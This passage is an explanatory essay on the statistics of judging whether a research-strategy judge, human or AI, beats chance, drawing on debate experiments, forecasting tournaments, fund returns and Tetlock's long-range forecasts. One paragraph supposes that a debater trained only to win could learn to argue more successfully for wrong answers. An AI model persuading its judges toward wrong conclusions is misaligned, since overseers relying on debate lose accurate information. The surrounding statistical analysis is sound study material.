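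The lab can also save on grading by checking only the decisions on which the judges disagree. When there are only two options, judges who agree are either both right or both wrong, so the outcome doesn't affect the comparison between them. Of the 122 decisions, the lab would have to learn the outcomes of only about 24. It could spend its money on those, for example by funding both options and seeing which does better. It would still have to wait for enough disagreements on decisions that can resolve.

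These are good approximations. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that some more exact versions of the test need at most three more pairs. A version that calculates its error rates from only the disagreements has noticeably less power.

To make a paired comparison, the lab has to keep every judge's verdict on every decision, not just the totals. Chandrahas (2026) had only total scores to work with in *evalci*, which reanalyses a published table of nine AI models tested on 14,042 questions. The analysis therefore had to treat the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. After a correction for the 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other, each 0.8 to 1.3 points, could have been due to chance. Question-by-question results might have separated some of these models.

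### Testing a debater

Every debate has a winner even if the decision never resolves, so the lab can measure a debater's win rate quickly. But a high win rate may show only that the debater is persuasive.

*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) reports that an AI system won 17 of 20 simulated debates against strategies written by people, including nine of ten when opposing a proposal and eight of ten when supporting one. A system with an even chance in each debate would win 17 or more only about once in 800 tries, so 20 debates are enough to show that the system could persuade its judge, another AI model. They don't show whether it would win more often when defending the better side, because nobody had established which side that was.

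Researchers often have each debater argue both sides and then average the results. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) does this because some answers may be easier to defend, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) does something similar in its rankings. The average is a fair measure of persuasiveness, but it doesn't show how much more often a debater wins when defending the better side, which is what the lab wants to know. A debater that wins 60% of the time on the better side and 50% on the worse side averages only 55%, yet it helps the judge more than one that wins 80% on either side.

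To detect the second debater's 10-point gap, the lab has to compare two win rates, both of which are uncertain. Call them a and b, and their average m. Stata's *power twoproportions* gives a formula that, for equal numbers of debates on each side, becomes

n per side = [(1.645 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))) / (a − b)]²

With win rates of 60% and 50%, this takes about 305 debates per side, or 610 in total. Each side needs twice as many as the 60% judge did, because the lab knows in advance that a coin is right half the time but has to measure how often the debater wins from the worse side.

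Each of these debates has to be about a resolved decision, since otherwise the lab can't tell which side was better. At ten resolved decisions a year, 610 debates would take 61 years. Holding every debate twice with the sides swapped would reduce the number of decisions needed to about 307 if the two results were independent. But if the judge tends to favour the same option whoever defends it, the debater will usually win one debate and lose the other, and the lab will learn less from each pair. If that happened on 80% of decisions, the lab would need about 490.

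The measurement is simpler when two copies of the same model debate each other. One copy is always on the better side, so its win rate is the judge's accuracy, which is how *Optimizing for Persuasion* defines it. 153 debates would be enough to detect a win rate of 60%. The result describes how well that judge and that debater work together, but doesn't show whether a different debater would help more.

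The gap could also be negative. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* studied panels of judges who discussed their verdicts. In panels of similar judges, when a single position was in the minority, judges who held the right answer gave it up more often than judges who held the wrong answer corrected themselves. The pattern reversed in panels of diverse judges, so it is not a general rule, but a debater trained only to win could plausibly learn to do better when arguing for the wrong answer.

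### When success is rare

Many research directions fail, so the lab may care less about choosing between two options than about finding the few projects that succeed. The comparison is then with the base rate instead of with 50%. Writing b for the base rate and p for the success rate among projects the judge endorses, the formula becomes

n = [(1.645 × √(b(1 − b)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − b)]²

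Suppose 10% of all projects succeed, but 20% of those the judge endorses do. The lab needs about 69 endorsed projects to detect this difference. About 14 of them would succeed, compared with about 7 at the general rate. NIST's example uses the same two percentages for defective products but needs a sample of 102, because it uses 90% power.

If the base rate is 1% and the judge raises it to 2%, the lab needs about 790 endorsed projects to tell skill from luck. The judge still doubles the chance of success, but the lab expects only about 16 successes from those projects, compared with 8 by luck. A judge who helps find very rare breakthroughs could be extremely valuable, but proving that with one lab's results would be almost impossible.

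Even these numbers hold only if the lab already knows the base rate. If it doesn't, it has to measure the success rate of comparable projects that the judge did not endorse. Telling a 20% success rate from a 10% one would then take about 157 endorsed projects and 157 others, so the lab would have to fund many projects that its judge had advised against.

### Decisions that share a cause

Research bets often share an assumption. Suppose eight of the lab's decisions depend on whether future models will still reason in text that people can read. A judge who expects this could be right or wrong on all eight for the same reason, so the eight results would give the lab little more evidence about the judge's skill than one would.

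Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of independent outcomes that would carry as much information as the ones observed. Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), in *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?*, give the formula for groups of equal size:

effective sample size = total outcomes / (1 + ρ × (group size − 1))

The correlation ρ runs from 0, when outcomes in a group are no more alike than any others, to 1, when all outcomes within each group are identical. For the lab, an outcome is whether the judge was right, not whether the project succeeded. If the lab has 40 decisions in five groups of eight, and ρ is 0.5, the effective sample size is 40/4.5, or about 9.

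Adding more decisions to the same five groups would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.5, a group can't provide more information than two independent decisions, however many it contains, so five groups can't provide more than ten. To match 153 independent decisions using groups of eight, the lab would need about 690 decisions spread over 86 groups.

If the lab ignores the problem, it will pass too many unskilled judges. Suppose a judge flips one coin for each of the five groups and applies the result to all eight decisions in it. The usual pass mark for 40 independent decisions is 26 correct, which a judge who guesses each decision separately reaches 4% of the time. The judge who flips one coin per group reaches it whenever at least four of the five flips are right, which happens 19% of the time.

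Nobody seems to have measured ρ for research-strategy decisions, so the value of 0.5 is only an illustration. Even a small ρ can matter. Killip and colleagues describe a medical trial with 128 patients spread over four doctors. The correlation between patients of the same doctor was 0.017, which reduced the effective sample size to 84 and the power from 80% to 61%.

Correlations in AI experiments can be far larger. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) tested models 13 times on each of 36 programming tasks. Depending on the model and the measure used, the 13 repeats provided as much information as between about one and five independent results. Miller found that accounting for groups of questions about the same passage tripled the margin of error on a reading benchmark, so its 9,622 questions were equivalent to only about 1,000 independent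 ones.

For the same reason, running each debate ten times doesn't give the lab ten times as much evidence. Repeats help only if the judge's verdict changes from run to run, because averaging then removes some of that randomness. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

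### Wrong grades

The lab may also record some outcomes incorrectly. Suppose it mislabels a random 15% of verdicts, marking right ones wrong and wrong ones right. A judge with a true accuracy of 60% will then appear to be right 57% of the time (0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15). The judge's measured edge over chance shrinks from 10 points to 7, and the number of decisions needed rises from 153 to about 313.

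If a share e of the labels is wrong, the observed edge is the true edge multiplied by 1 − 2e, and the number of decisions needed grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2e)². At 25% wrong labels, a judge who is right 60% of the time appears to be right 55% of the time, and the lab needs about 616 decisions. When criteria are vague, the lab could include borderline cases to get more results, but if it grades them badly it may end up with less information than before.

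Mistakes that favour the judge are worse, because more data doesn't fix them. Suppose the grader accepts every right verdict and 15% of wrong ones. A judge who guesses will appear to be right 57.5% of the time, and will pass the 153-decision test about half the time instead of 5%. With thousands of decisions, the same judge would almost certainly pass. A lab that let staff grade their own predictions, as Open Philanthropy usually did, would risk this error.

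Random grading errors and shared causes can occur together. If 15% of labels are wrong and the decisions come in groups of eight with a correlation of 0.5, the lab needs roughly 840 resolved decisions to detect a 60% judge, which would take about 84 years at ten usable decisions a year. The total is less than 313 × 4.5 because random errors also make the results within a group less alike.

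## How long have other fields needed to tell skill from luck?

Forecasting tournaments can identify skilled forecasters within a year because hundreds of people forecast more than 100 questions that all resolve within months. Investors can need decades to find out whether a fund manager is skilled. The imaginary lab's problem is most like that of researchers who study company strategy, who still disagree about how much a chief executive matters despite having records of thousands of firms, some spanning more than forty years.

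### The top 2%

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, paid five university groups to compete at forecasting world events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), some of whom belonged to the Good Judgment Project, report in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that the project won in all four years. One of its methods was to group the most accurate 2% of its volunteers each year, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams.

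The project chose them only by their rank at the end of a season of about nine months and over 100 questions. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) recommends the same approach for anyone who has the resources: starting with thousands of forecasters, asking at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the top 2%. With ten usable decisions a year, the lab would need ten years to collect 100 outcomes.

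The lab would also have no crowd to compare its judge with. When hundreds of people answer the same question, the organisers can see how hard it was and score each person against the others. If the lab's only judge gets a decision wrong, the lab can't tell whether a better judge would have got it right.

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters, the top 2% of forecasters in a given year, kept that status the next year. If the rankings had been pure luck, only about 2% would have. The project's researchers had expected more regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones because luck contributed to them. But superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years running, across hundreds of questions (*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of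 Improving Probabilistic Predictions*).

The 70% is harder to interpret because it reflects the elite teams as well as the people in them. Mellers and colleagues found that in every year of the competition, people who worked in teams were more accurate than people who worked alone. Someone who reached the top 2% partly by luck would have had excellent teammates the following year, who could have kept that person's accuracy high even without the luck.

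The superforecasters' advantage seems to have lasted. Good Judgment's white paper *Superforecasters* (2021) reports that their error scores were 36% lower than those of people on the company's public forecasting site, averaged over 16,358 daily comparisons. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an obvious interest in this result. Many of the comparisons must also cover the same question on successive days, so the number of independent outcomes is much smaller than 16,358.

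### From one season to the next

Correlations across all forecasters avoid the problem of the elite teams. A correlation of 1 would mean that accuracy on one set of questions perfectly predicts accuracy on another, and 0 would mean that it doesn't help at all. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected these from earlier studies:

| What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, two random halves of each person's questions | 0.75 |
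| Good Judgment Project, rank by Brier score in successive seasons | 0.37 and 0.44 |
| Good Judgment Project, rank by prediction-market earnings in successive seasons | 0.25 and 0.18 |
| Later IARPA tournament, volunteers, first and second half of a season | 0.36 |
| Later IARPA tournament, paid workers, first and second half of a season | 0.54 |

All of these are above zero, so forecasting skill exists and lasts at least a year. They differ partly because people answered different numbers of questions. The volunteers in the later tournament answered 14 questions each on average, about seven in each half of the season, while the paid workers answered 55.

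Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, found a higher season-to-season correlation of 0.70 in the Good Judgment Project's data. But they multiplied each person's accuracy score by the share of questions that the person answered, so some of the 0.70 probably comes from the same people being active every year. The correlation between a person's record in one season and the accuracy of their single forecasts in the next was only 0.13. Luck affects a single outcome so much that even a good record predicts it poorly, and a lab that makes one very large bet on its judge's advice should expect the judge's record to predict the result just as poorly.

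### How many questions before a record is useful?

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu measured how a track record becomes more informative as questions resolve in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021). They used data from the later IARPA tournament, in which 326 volunteers forecast 188 geopolitical questions between March and November 2018. The questions stayed open for 68 days on average. The researchers put the questions in order of resolution date and estimated each person's skill from the first ten, then the first 20, and so on up to 80. They used each estimate to predict the person's accuracy on the last 108.

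Everyone had also taken tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. Before any questions had resolved, level of education was the best predictor of accuracy, though the tests helped too. Once 20 had resolved, past performance was a better predictor, and it kept improving up to 80. However, past performance included how often people made forecasts, which predicted later accuracy better than earlier accuracy did when fewer than 40 questions had resolved. By a measure that penalises complicated models, the performance data was not clearly worth adding until about 60 questions had resolved.

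After 80 questions, the best model, which also used test results and facts like age and education, explained 57% of the differences in accuracy between volunteers. In 2019, when 547 paid workers forecast 398 questions, the same kind of model explained only 35% of the differences after 80 questions and 53% after 200.

Twenty questions were enough to make past performance a better guide than a set of tests for ranking hundreds of people. The lab would reach twenty usable decisions in two years, but it would need far more to show that one particular person is better than chance, as the earlier calculations for a 60% judge show.

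The scoring method also affects how quickly skill shows up. The researchers' best model used item response theory, which exam designers developed to account for how well each question separates strong candidates from weak ones. It also corrected for how close each forecast was to the resolution date, since forecasting gets easier as that date approaches. When the model used a simple average of accuracy on each question instead, it explained only 34% of the differences between volunteers after 80 questions. The gap was smaller among the paid workers, where the best model explained 53% after 200 questions and the simple average 41%. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023), in *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*, likewise propose finding skilled forecasters sooner by changing how organisers score them. The lab could not use item response theory with a single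 judge, because the method estimates how informative a question is by comparing many people's answers to it.

### When a season is not enough

Even tournaments sometimes fail to show which of two groups is more skilled. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a forum post, reports four quarterly contests between professional forecasters and AI systems, starting in the third quarter of 2024. The professionals led in all four. In the last quarter of 2024, though, their estimated lead was 8.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from an 18.8-point lead for the professionals to a 1-point lead for the AI systems. That quarter's result alone could not rule out luck. The gaps in the next two quarters were 17.7 and 20 points, which luck is unlikely to explain.

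The questions closest to research strategy have the fewest outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts in the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity performed about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters' skill may carry over less well to these subjects, or the experts' knowledge may have made up for their lesser forecasting skill. It is also possible that one group was moderately better and 38 questions were too few to show it.

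### Why fund managers need decades

Skill was harder to see in the Good Judgment Project when it was measured by market earnings, probably because traders profit only when they know something the price doesn't already reflect. Professional investors have the same difficulty.

Investors usually judge a fund manager by excess return, which is the return above that of a benchmark portfolio with similar risk. Suppose a manager's true excess return averages 2% a year, with a standard deviation of 4%. To see whether the record could be luck, researchers divide the average excess return by the uncertainty in that average. The result is called a t-statistic, and by convention a value of about 2 is enough to reject luck. After n years, this manager's t-statistic will on average be

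t = (2% / 4%) × √n

which reaches 2 after 16 years. Even then, the manager has only about an even chance of passing, because half of all managers with the same skill would have had a slightly unlucky record. With the error rates that the lab used earlier, the test would take about 25 years. A judge with a true accuracy of 60% and ten usable decisions a year needs about 15.

Measuring returns monthly instead of yearly doesn't reduce the time needed. The average monthly excess return is a twelfth of the yearly one, but the standard deviation falls only by a factor of √12, so the manager needs 192 months, which is still 16 years. The lab would also gain little by grading its interpretability project every month, because every grade would measure the same decision. A manager who made four times as many independent bets of the same quality each year would need only four years.

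### How many funds beat luck?

With thousands of funds, researchers can estimate how many managers are skilled even when they can't be sure about any one of them. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, studied more than 3,000 US stock funds from 1984 to 2006. They subtracted each fund's estimated average excess return from its monthly results to create imaginary funds with the same ups and downs but no skill. Then they drew months at random to build 10,000 alternative histories, and compared the funds' t-statistics in these histories with the real ones. Each history used the same random months for every fund, so funds that tended to rise and fall together still did.

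After fees, even the best real funds did no better than the luckiest imaginary ones, so few managers seemed to have enough skill to cover their costs. When Fama and French added the fees back, the best funds did better and the worst did worse than luck would explain.

Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, estimated how many funds had good records by luck. For each fund, they calculated a p-value, the chance that a fund with no true excess return would have a record at least as extreme. Funds with no true excess return have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while skilled and unskilled funds mostly have p-values near 0. They could therefore estimate how many funds had no true excess return from the number of high p-values. For example, if 600 of 2,000 funds have p-values above 0.6, which is two fifths of the range, about 1,500 funds (600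 ÷ 0.4) have no true excess return. If the test wrongly identifies 2.5% of these funds as having significantly positive returns, about 38 of the 1,500 would pass it by luck.

They applied this to 2,076 US funds and estimated that about 75% had no true excess return after fees, 24% had a negative one, and only 0.6% had a positive one. The last figure is so small that the true share could easily be zero. Their estimate of that share for 1990 was about 14%.

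A manager in the 75% may still have skill. Someone who beats the market by 1% a year and charges 1% has no excess return after fees. A small edge can also be very hard to detect. If a manager's average annual excess return is a tenth of its standard deviation, the average t-statistic reaches 2 only after 400 years, so these methods could miss many managers with modest skill.

Fund results are much easier to evaluate than the lab's, because everyone agrees on how much money a fund made and a benchmark shows roughly what that money would have earned elsewhere. The lab has no benchmark for the training method it turned down. But a fund manager competes against prices that already reflect what other investors know. Research directions have no such prices, so a good judge of research may find it easier to get a large edge, and a large edge takes less time to confirm.

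### Picking the best of many

Researchers who look at thousands of funds will always find some with spectacular records. The lab would have the same problem if it tried out many judges, which is easy to do with AI. Suppose it writes 100 different sets of instructions for its judge model and tests each on the same ten resolved decisions. If every version is just guessing, each has a 1.1% chance of getting nine or more right. If the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one version does so is

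1 − (1 − 0.0107)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 66%

The lab would probably adopt the winner, which would then get about half of its next decisions right. Even a perfect score would not be convincing, because there is a 9% chance that at least one of the 100 gets all ten. Versions of the same model will tend to make the same guesses, which lowers these chances, but it is hard to know by how much.

The lab could correct for this by raising the pass mark until there is only a 5% chance that any of 100 unskilled judges passes. Each judge's false-positive rate must then be about 0.05%. To detect a judge with a true accuracy of 60%, the lab would need about 423 resolved decisions instead of 153. It could also pick the winner on one set of decisions and test only the winner on a new set, which would need only the usual 153 decisions. The Good Judgment Project did something similar when it followed its superforecasters into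 the next season.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that leading AI models were probably as accurate as superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and for these, forecasters see the market price from ten days before their answers are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether AI forecasters could beat the market, using scores that compare each forecast with the price on the due date. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

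Without the correction, two entries seemed to beat the price, an AI system called Cassi and the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. About 90 of the 527 entries could plausibly have had a true edge of zero, and if all 90 did, around two would seem to beat the price by luck. Dominus argues that the two results still count because other people had singled out these entries before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who had a reputation long before this benchmark existed, but less convincing for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out for its high score on these same market questions.

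Picking winners from short records also favours overconfident judges. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* warns that counting someone's best rankings or top-ten finishes would have this effect, because overconfidence hurts a forecaster's scores in the long run but can amplify good luck in the short run. Suppose a project has a 70% chance of success, and one judge says 70% while another says 99%. The overconfident judge will get the better Brier score 70% of the time, whenever the project succeeds. Over ten such projects, the overconfident judge comes out ahead only about 15% of the time. But if a lab tries many overconfident judges on ten projects, one of them could easily finish first.

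### How long must a company excel?

Company strategy is a closer match for the lab's decisions. A company makes a few large bets that take years to play out, and it rarely learns what would have happened if it had chosen differently. A recession or a new technology can also make many of its decisions look good or bad at once.

Success tends to persist from year to year even without continued skill, which makes a long run of good results weaker evidence of skill. Suppose 5,000 companies are all equally well run, and a company in the top tenth for profitability has a 50% chance of staying there the next year, perhaps because it has loyal customers or a patent. Each year, 500 companies are in the top tenth. About 31 of them will have a five-year streak, and about one will have a ten-year streak. A streak would have to last 15 years before the chance of seeing one by luck fell below 5%. If each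 year were independent, with a 10% chance of being in the top tenth, five years would be enough to meet that threshold.

Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How Long Must a Firm Be Great to Rule Out Chance?*, made a much more careful version of this calculation with data on US companies from 1965 to 2008. They ranked companies each year by return on assets (profit relative to what the company owns) and by Tobin's q (market value relative to the cost of replacing its assets). They estimated from the data how likely a company was to move from any rank to any other within a year. They then simulated companies that moved between ranks at random with those probabilities, and counted how often these companies did very well.

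Many more companies sustained high performance than the simulations produced, so luck does not explain all of it. But this doesn't show that their managers were skilled, because a company can stay ahead thanks to a brand or a natural resource it had before they arrived. Similarly, a lab with more computing power than its rivals could have a long run of successful projects even if the person choosing them had mediocre judgment.

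The lab also lacks most of what made this study possible. Companies publish accounts every year in a standard format, so researchers could rank thousands of them on the same scale for more than four decades. Research labs have no equivalent of profit. Even if they did, there would be too few large AI labs to estimate how often one of them would do well by luck.

### Do chief executives matter?

Studies of chief executives come closer to testing the person making the decisions rather than the organisation. Researchers divide the variation in companies' yearly performance into parts associated with the year, the industry, the company and the chief executive (the "CEO effect"), plus an unexplained remainder.

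Chance alone can produce an apparent CEO effect. Suppose a company's profits vary at random for 20 years under four chief executives, each serving five years. Their average profits will differ a little because five years is too short for luck to even out. These differences will account for about 16% of the variation in profits (3/19). With ten chief executives serving two years each, the false effect rises to about 47% (9/19). If a lab replaced its judge every few months, some judges would seem much better than others even if they were all equally good, because their terms would be so short.

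Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that much of the effect in earlier studies could be chance of this kind. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger than Chance*, disagreed. They used multilevel models, which allow for the noise in each chief executive's average before estimating how much chief executives really differ. They found a substantial effect in real companies, although such a model would find an effect close to zero in the example with random profits. Fitza replied the same year that the effect was mostly due to chance.

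Quigley and Graffin's method seems better suited to the problem because it corrects for the error in the example. But even if they are right, they have shown only that chief executives differ, which is much easier than showing that a particular one is good. Similarly, a group of labs might pool the records of many judges and establish that some are better than others at judging research strategy, without learning which ones to trust.

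## Does the accuracy of long-range forecasts fall to chance?

Forecasts usually become less accurate as the horizon gets longer, but nobody has shown that their accuracy generally falls to chance after five years. In one small study, experts on nuclear weapons still did much better than a demanding baseline after 25 years. But many people who recently forecast AI progress were far off after only two or three years.

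The imaginary lab needs to know how quickly skill fades at longer ranges because its sample sizes so far assume that skill doesn't fade. If a judge's edge is smaller on decisions that take longer to resolve, the lab will learn less about the judge from each of those results, despite waiting longer for them.

### Where the claim comes from

People who say that long-range forecasts are no better than chance usually rely on the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or the economy ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", apart from a few lucky hits. They attributed this to the large, unpredictable consequences that tiny events can have in a complex system. They also wrote that expert accuracy in Tetlock's own research "declined toward chance five years out".

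That research was Expert Political Judgment, a project Tetlock described in a 2005 book of the same name. Popular accounts were harsher. According to Big Think, 284 experts made 82,361 predictions and did little better than "a dart-throwing chimpanzee". The Washington Times (2012) applied the comparison only to long-term predictions, and quoted Tetlock as saying that people can beat the chimp "by pretty good margins" in the short term.

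Accuracy can decline toward chance and still be well above it, so the size of the decline matters.

### How far did accuracy fall in five years?

Tetlock asked each expert about four countries, two inside their field and two outside it, with about 17 questions per country. The questions covered about 60 countries altogether and concerned economic growth, elections, taxes, defence spending and wars. Most had three possible answers, and the expert gave a probability for each. For example, economic growth over the next five years could speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Since the answers covered every possibility without overlapping, a random guesser would be right a third of the time on these questions.

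The forecasts had horizons of one to 25 years, but when the book came out, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. The book's "short-term" forecasts are for one or two years ahead, and its "long-term" forecasts are mostly for three to five. It therefore provides almost no evidence about the accuracy of forecasts more than ten years ahead.

Muehlhauser reproduces the book's scores for both groups of forecasts. Lower calibration scores and higher discrimination scores are better. The other two columns use Tetlock's guide to convert the calibration score into the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and the discrimination score into the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts predicted.

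| Forecasts | Calibration score | Typical gap (percentage points) | Discrimination score | Variation predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | .023 | 15 | .027 | 16% |
| Experts, long-term | .026 | 16 | .021 | 13% |
| Non-experts, short-term | .024 | 15 | .023 | 14% |
| Non-experts, long-term | .020 | 14 | .021 | 13% |

A forecaster who could not tell likely events from unlikely ones would have a discrimination score of zero. The experts' discrimination scores were about a fifth lower for long-term forecasts than for short-term ones. The non-experts' scores fell less, and their calibration improved. Muehlhauser had expected a bigger drop after hearing the claim that accuracy falls to chance. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, likewise suggests that Tetlock may have been too pessimistic about his own data, because the experts stayed significantly above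 chance.

The comparison is reasonably fair, since Tetlock asked about much the same outcomes over both periods, such as the next election and the next two elections. The more notable result is that the experts could predict little at any horizon. Even one or two years ahead, their forecasts captured only about 16% of the variation, and specialists were barely more accurate than people from other fields. A lab that worries about its judge's accuracy at five years should therefore probably also worry about it at one year.

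Tetlock has since described the project more cautiously. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), he and his co-authors write that the project did not show that forecasting beyond three or five years is futile, because it had no data directly on that question. They also reject the chimp comparison, though they agree that experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation from base rates on subjects like leadership changes and economic indicators.

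### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

The same paper reports on some of the forecasts that had not come due by 2005. Tetlock had asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. A country counted only if it had declared its nuclear weapons and carried out at least one verifiable test. In 1997 he also asked which countries would lose territory to secession or have their borders changed by force or negotiation. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

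Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly. They thought it would be absurd to ask who would be US president in 25 years, but too easy to ask whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb, so they picked countries where change was plausible. Over 25 years, the answer turned out to be yes for 12% of the questions about nuclear weapons and 23% of those about borders.

People counted as experts if the subject was a central part of their professional work. There were four nuclear experts in 1988, and eleven nuclear experts and nine border experts in 1997. They had little time and spent about a minute on each country. They also had to answer in steps of 10%, so anyone who thought a country had a 3% chance of going nuclear had to write zero. As a result, 65% of answers were zero.

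The researchers compared these forecasts with two simple rules. One always predicts no change, and the other, the base-rate rule, assigns every country a probability equal to the true frequency of change over the period, such as 12% for nuclear weapons over 25 years. The base-rate rule is hard to beat because it uses frequencies that nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better.

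| Subject and horizon | Experts | Non-experts | Base-rate rule | No-change rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | .02 | .03 | .02 | .02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | .03 | .06 | .09 | .10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | .05 | .08 | .10 | .12 |
| Borders, 5 years | .06 | .06 | .09 | .10 |
| Borders, 10 years | .07 | .07 | .11 | .13 |
| Borders, 25 years | .15 | .15 | .17 | .23 |

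All the forecasters' scores get worse over longer periods, but so do the base-rate rule's, because more countries change in 25 years than in five. The gap between the two is therefore more informative. On nuclear weapons, the experts' error was about a third of the rule's at ten years and half of it at 25. On borders, both groups' errors were about a third lower than the rule's at five and ten years, but only about an eighth lower at 25. So skill on borders shrank, but it hadn't quite disappeared after 25 years.

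The nuclear experts were also better than non-experts at distinguishing countries that went nuclear from those that didn't. In 25-year forecasts, experts gave the two groups average probabilities of 72% and 9%, while non-experts gave them 52% and 13%. When experts put a country above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts, so they were not simply giving every country a high probability. Expertise made no significant difference in forecasts about borders.

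Long-range forecasting is difficult partly because it requires compounding probabilities over time. If a country has a 10% chance of going nuclear in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most people who gave a five-year chance of 10% or more gave a lower 25-year chance than this formula would. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula. Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy most at 25 years, which suggests that much of the error at that horizon was random variation in individual judgments.

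### Three countries and 126 comparisons

Tetlock and colleagues tested whether the nuclear experts' advantage could be luck by comparing the two groups' scores on 126 country-period pairs. They got a t-statistic of 4.5, which would be very unlikely by chance if the pairs were independent. But the pairs are far from independent, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and these three countries account for all ten pairs in which the answer was yes. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that those ten pairs produced more than half of the experts' advantage.

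Even the three changes were not fully independent, since Pakistan's tests in 1998 followed India's. The other pairs overlap too. There were only 23 candidates, counting terrorist groups as one, and Tetlock asked about 19 of them in both years. A country that had no bomb after 25 years also had none after five or ten. If results for the same country had a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size would be about 38, and the t-statistic would fall to about 2.5. That might still be enough to reject luck as an explanation, but the real correlation is unknown and the calculation leaves out the link between India and Pakistan.

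The border questions provide somewhat more evidence, with nine changes among 40 questions. But several of these also shared a cause. Ethiopia was involved in three of the nine, Russia in two and Serbia in two.

The paper also extends the accuracy curves to 50 and 100 years. On this projection, nuclear experts' forecasts would still be more accurate at 100 years than always saying 50%, while forecasts about borders would lose that advantage just after 50 years. This is weak evidence, because the curves rest on only three horizons and always saying 50% does very badly on rare events. It scores .25, worse than the .12 for assuming that no country will go nuclear within 25 years.

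### What sceptics and moderates make of it

Tetlock and colleagues describe how two camps could read these results. Radical sceptics think small accidents push history off course so often that long-range forecasting is futile. They can object that the researchers picked slow-moving subjects in a fairly calm period, that expertise didn't help at all on borders, and that any careful newspaper reader could have ruled out Sweden or Brazil as nuclear powers.

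The moderates, whom the paper calls meliorists, think some subjects are predictable and others aren't. They reply that the nuclear experts also beat non-experts on the hard cases alone, whether those are the three countries that changed, those three plus Iran, or those four plus Iraq, Syria and Libya. They can explain the failure on borders by pointing out that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while nobody has an equally good theory of secession. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the verge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea, which carried out its first test nine years later, was "5 to 10 years away".

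The researchers also checked how much the results depended on events that nearly happened. If Iran had acquired nuclear weapons by 2022, the experts' advantage would have been slightly larger. But the experts gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, while non-experts gave it 13%. If a nuclear war had occurred before 2007, the experts would have scored worse on that question, with .85 against the non-experts' .73. A forecaster can therefore build an excellent record over decades by underrating a disaster that happens not to occur.

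The moderates have the stronger argument on whether accuracy always falls to chance. The sceptics claim that it does, so a single convincing counterexample would refute them, and the nuclear forecasts are a plausible one. But the sceptics are right that nobody can estimate how often long-range forecasts work from two hand-picked subjects. Tetlock and colleagues largely accept this. They had expected so little skill in 25-year forecasts that they never designed the study properly, and they propose that the two camps agree on bets before the next study.

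The outcomes of most of the lab's decisions are probably harder to forecast than either subject. There is no list of research directions that have changed slowly for decades, and experts have no equivalent of satellite imagery for observing a promising idea as it develops. Still, some research questions, such as how much computing power a method will need, depend on stable physical or economic constraints. A judge might forecast the answers to these well even when it can't forecast which idea will succeed.

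### A year ahead in the Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project mostly used horizons of one to six months, but some questions stayed open for more than a year. Muehlhauser reproduces a graph from the project's unpublished report showing how accuracy changed as the closing date approached. The graph measures discrimination using AUC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to an event that happens than to one that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

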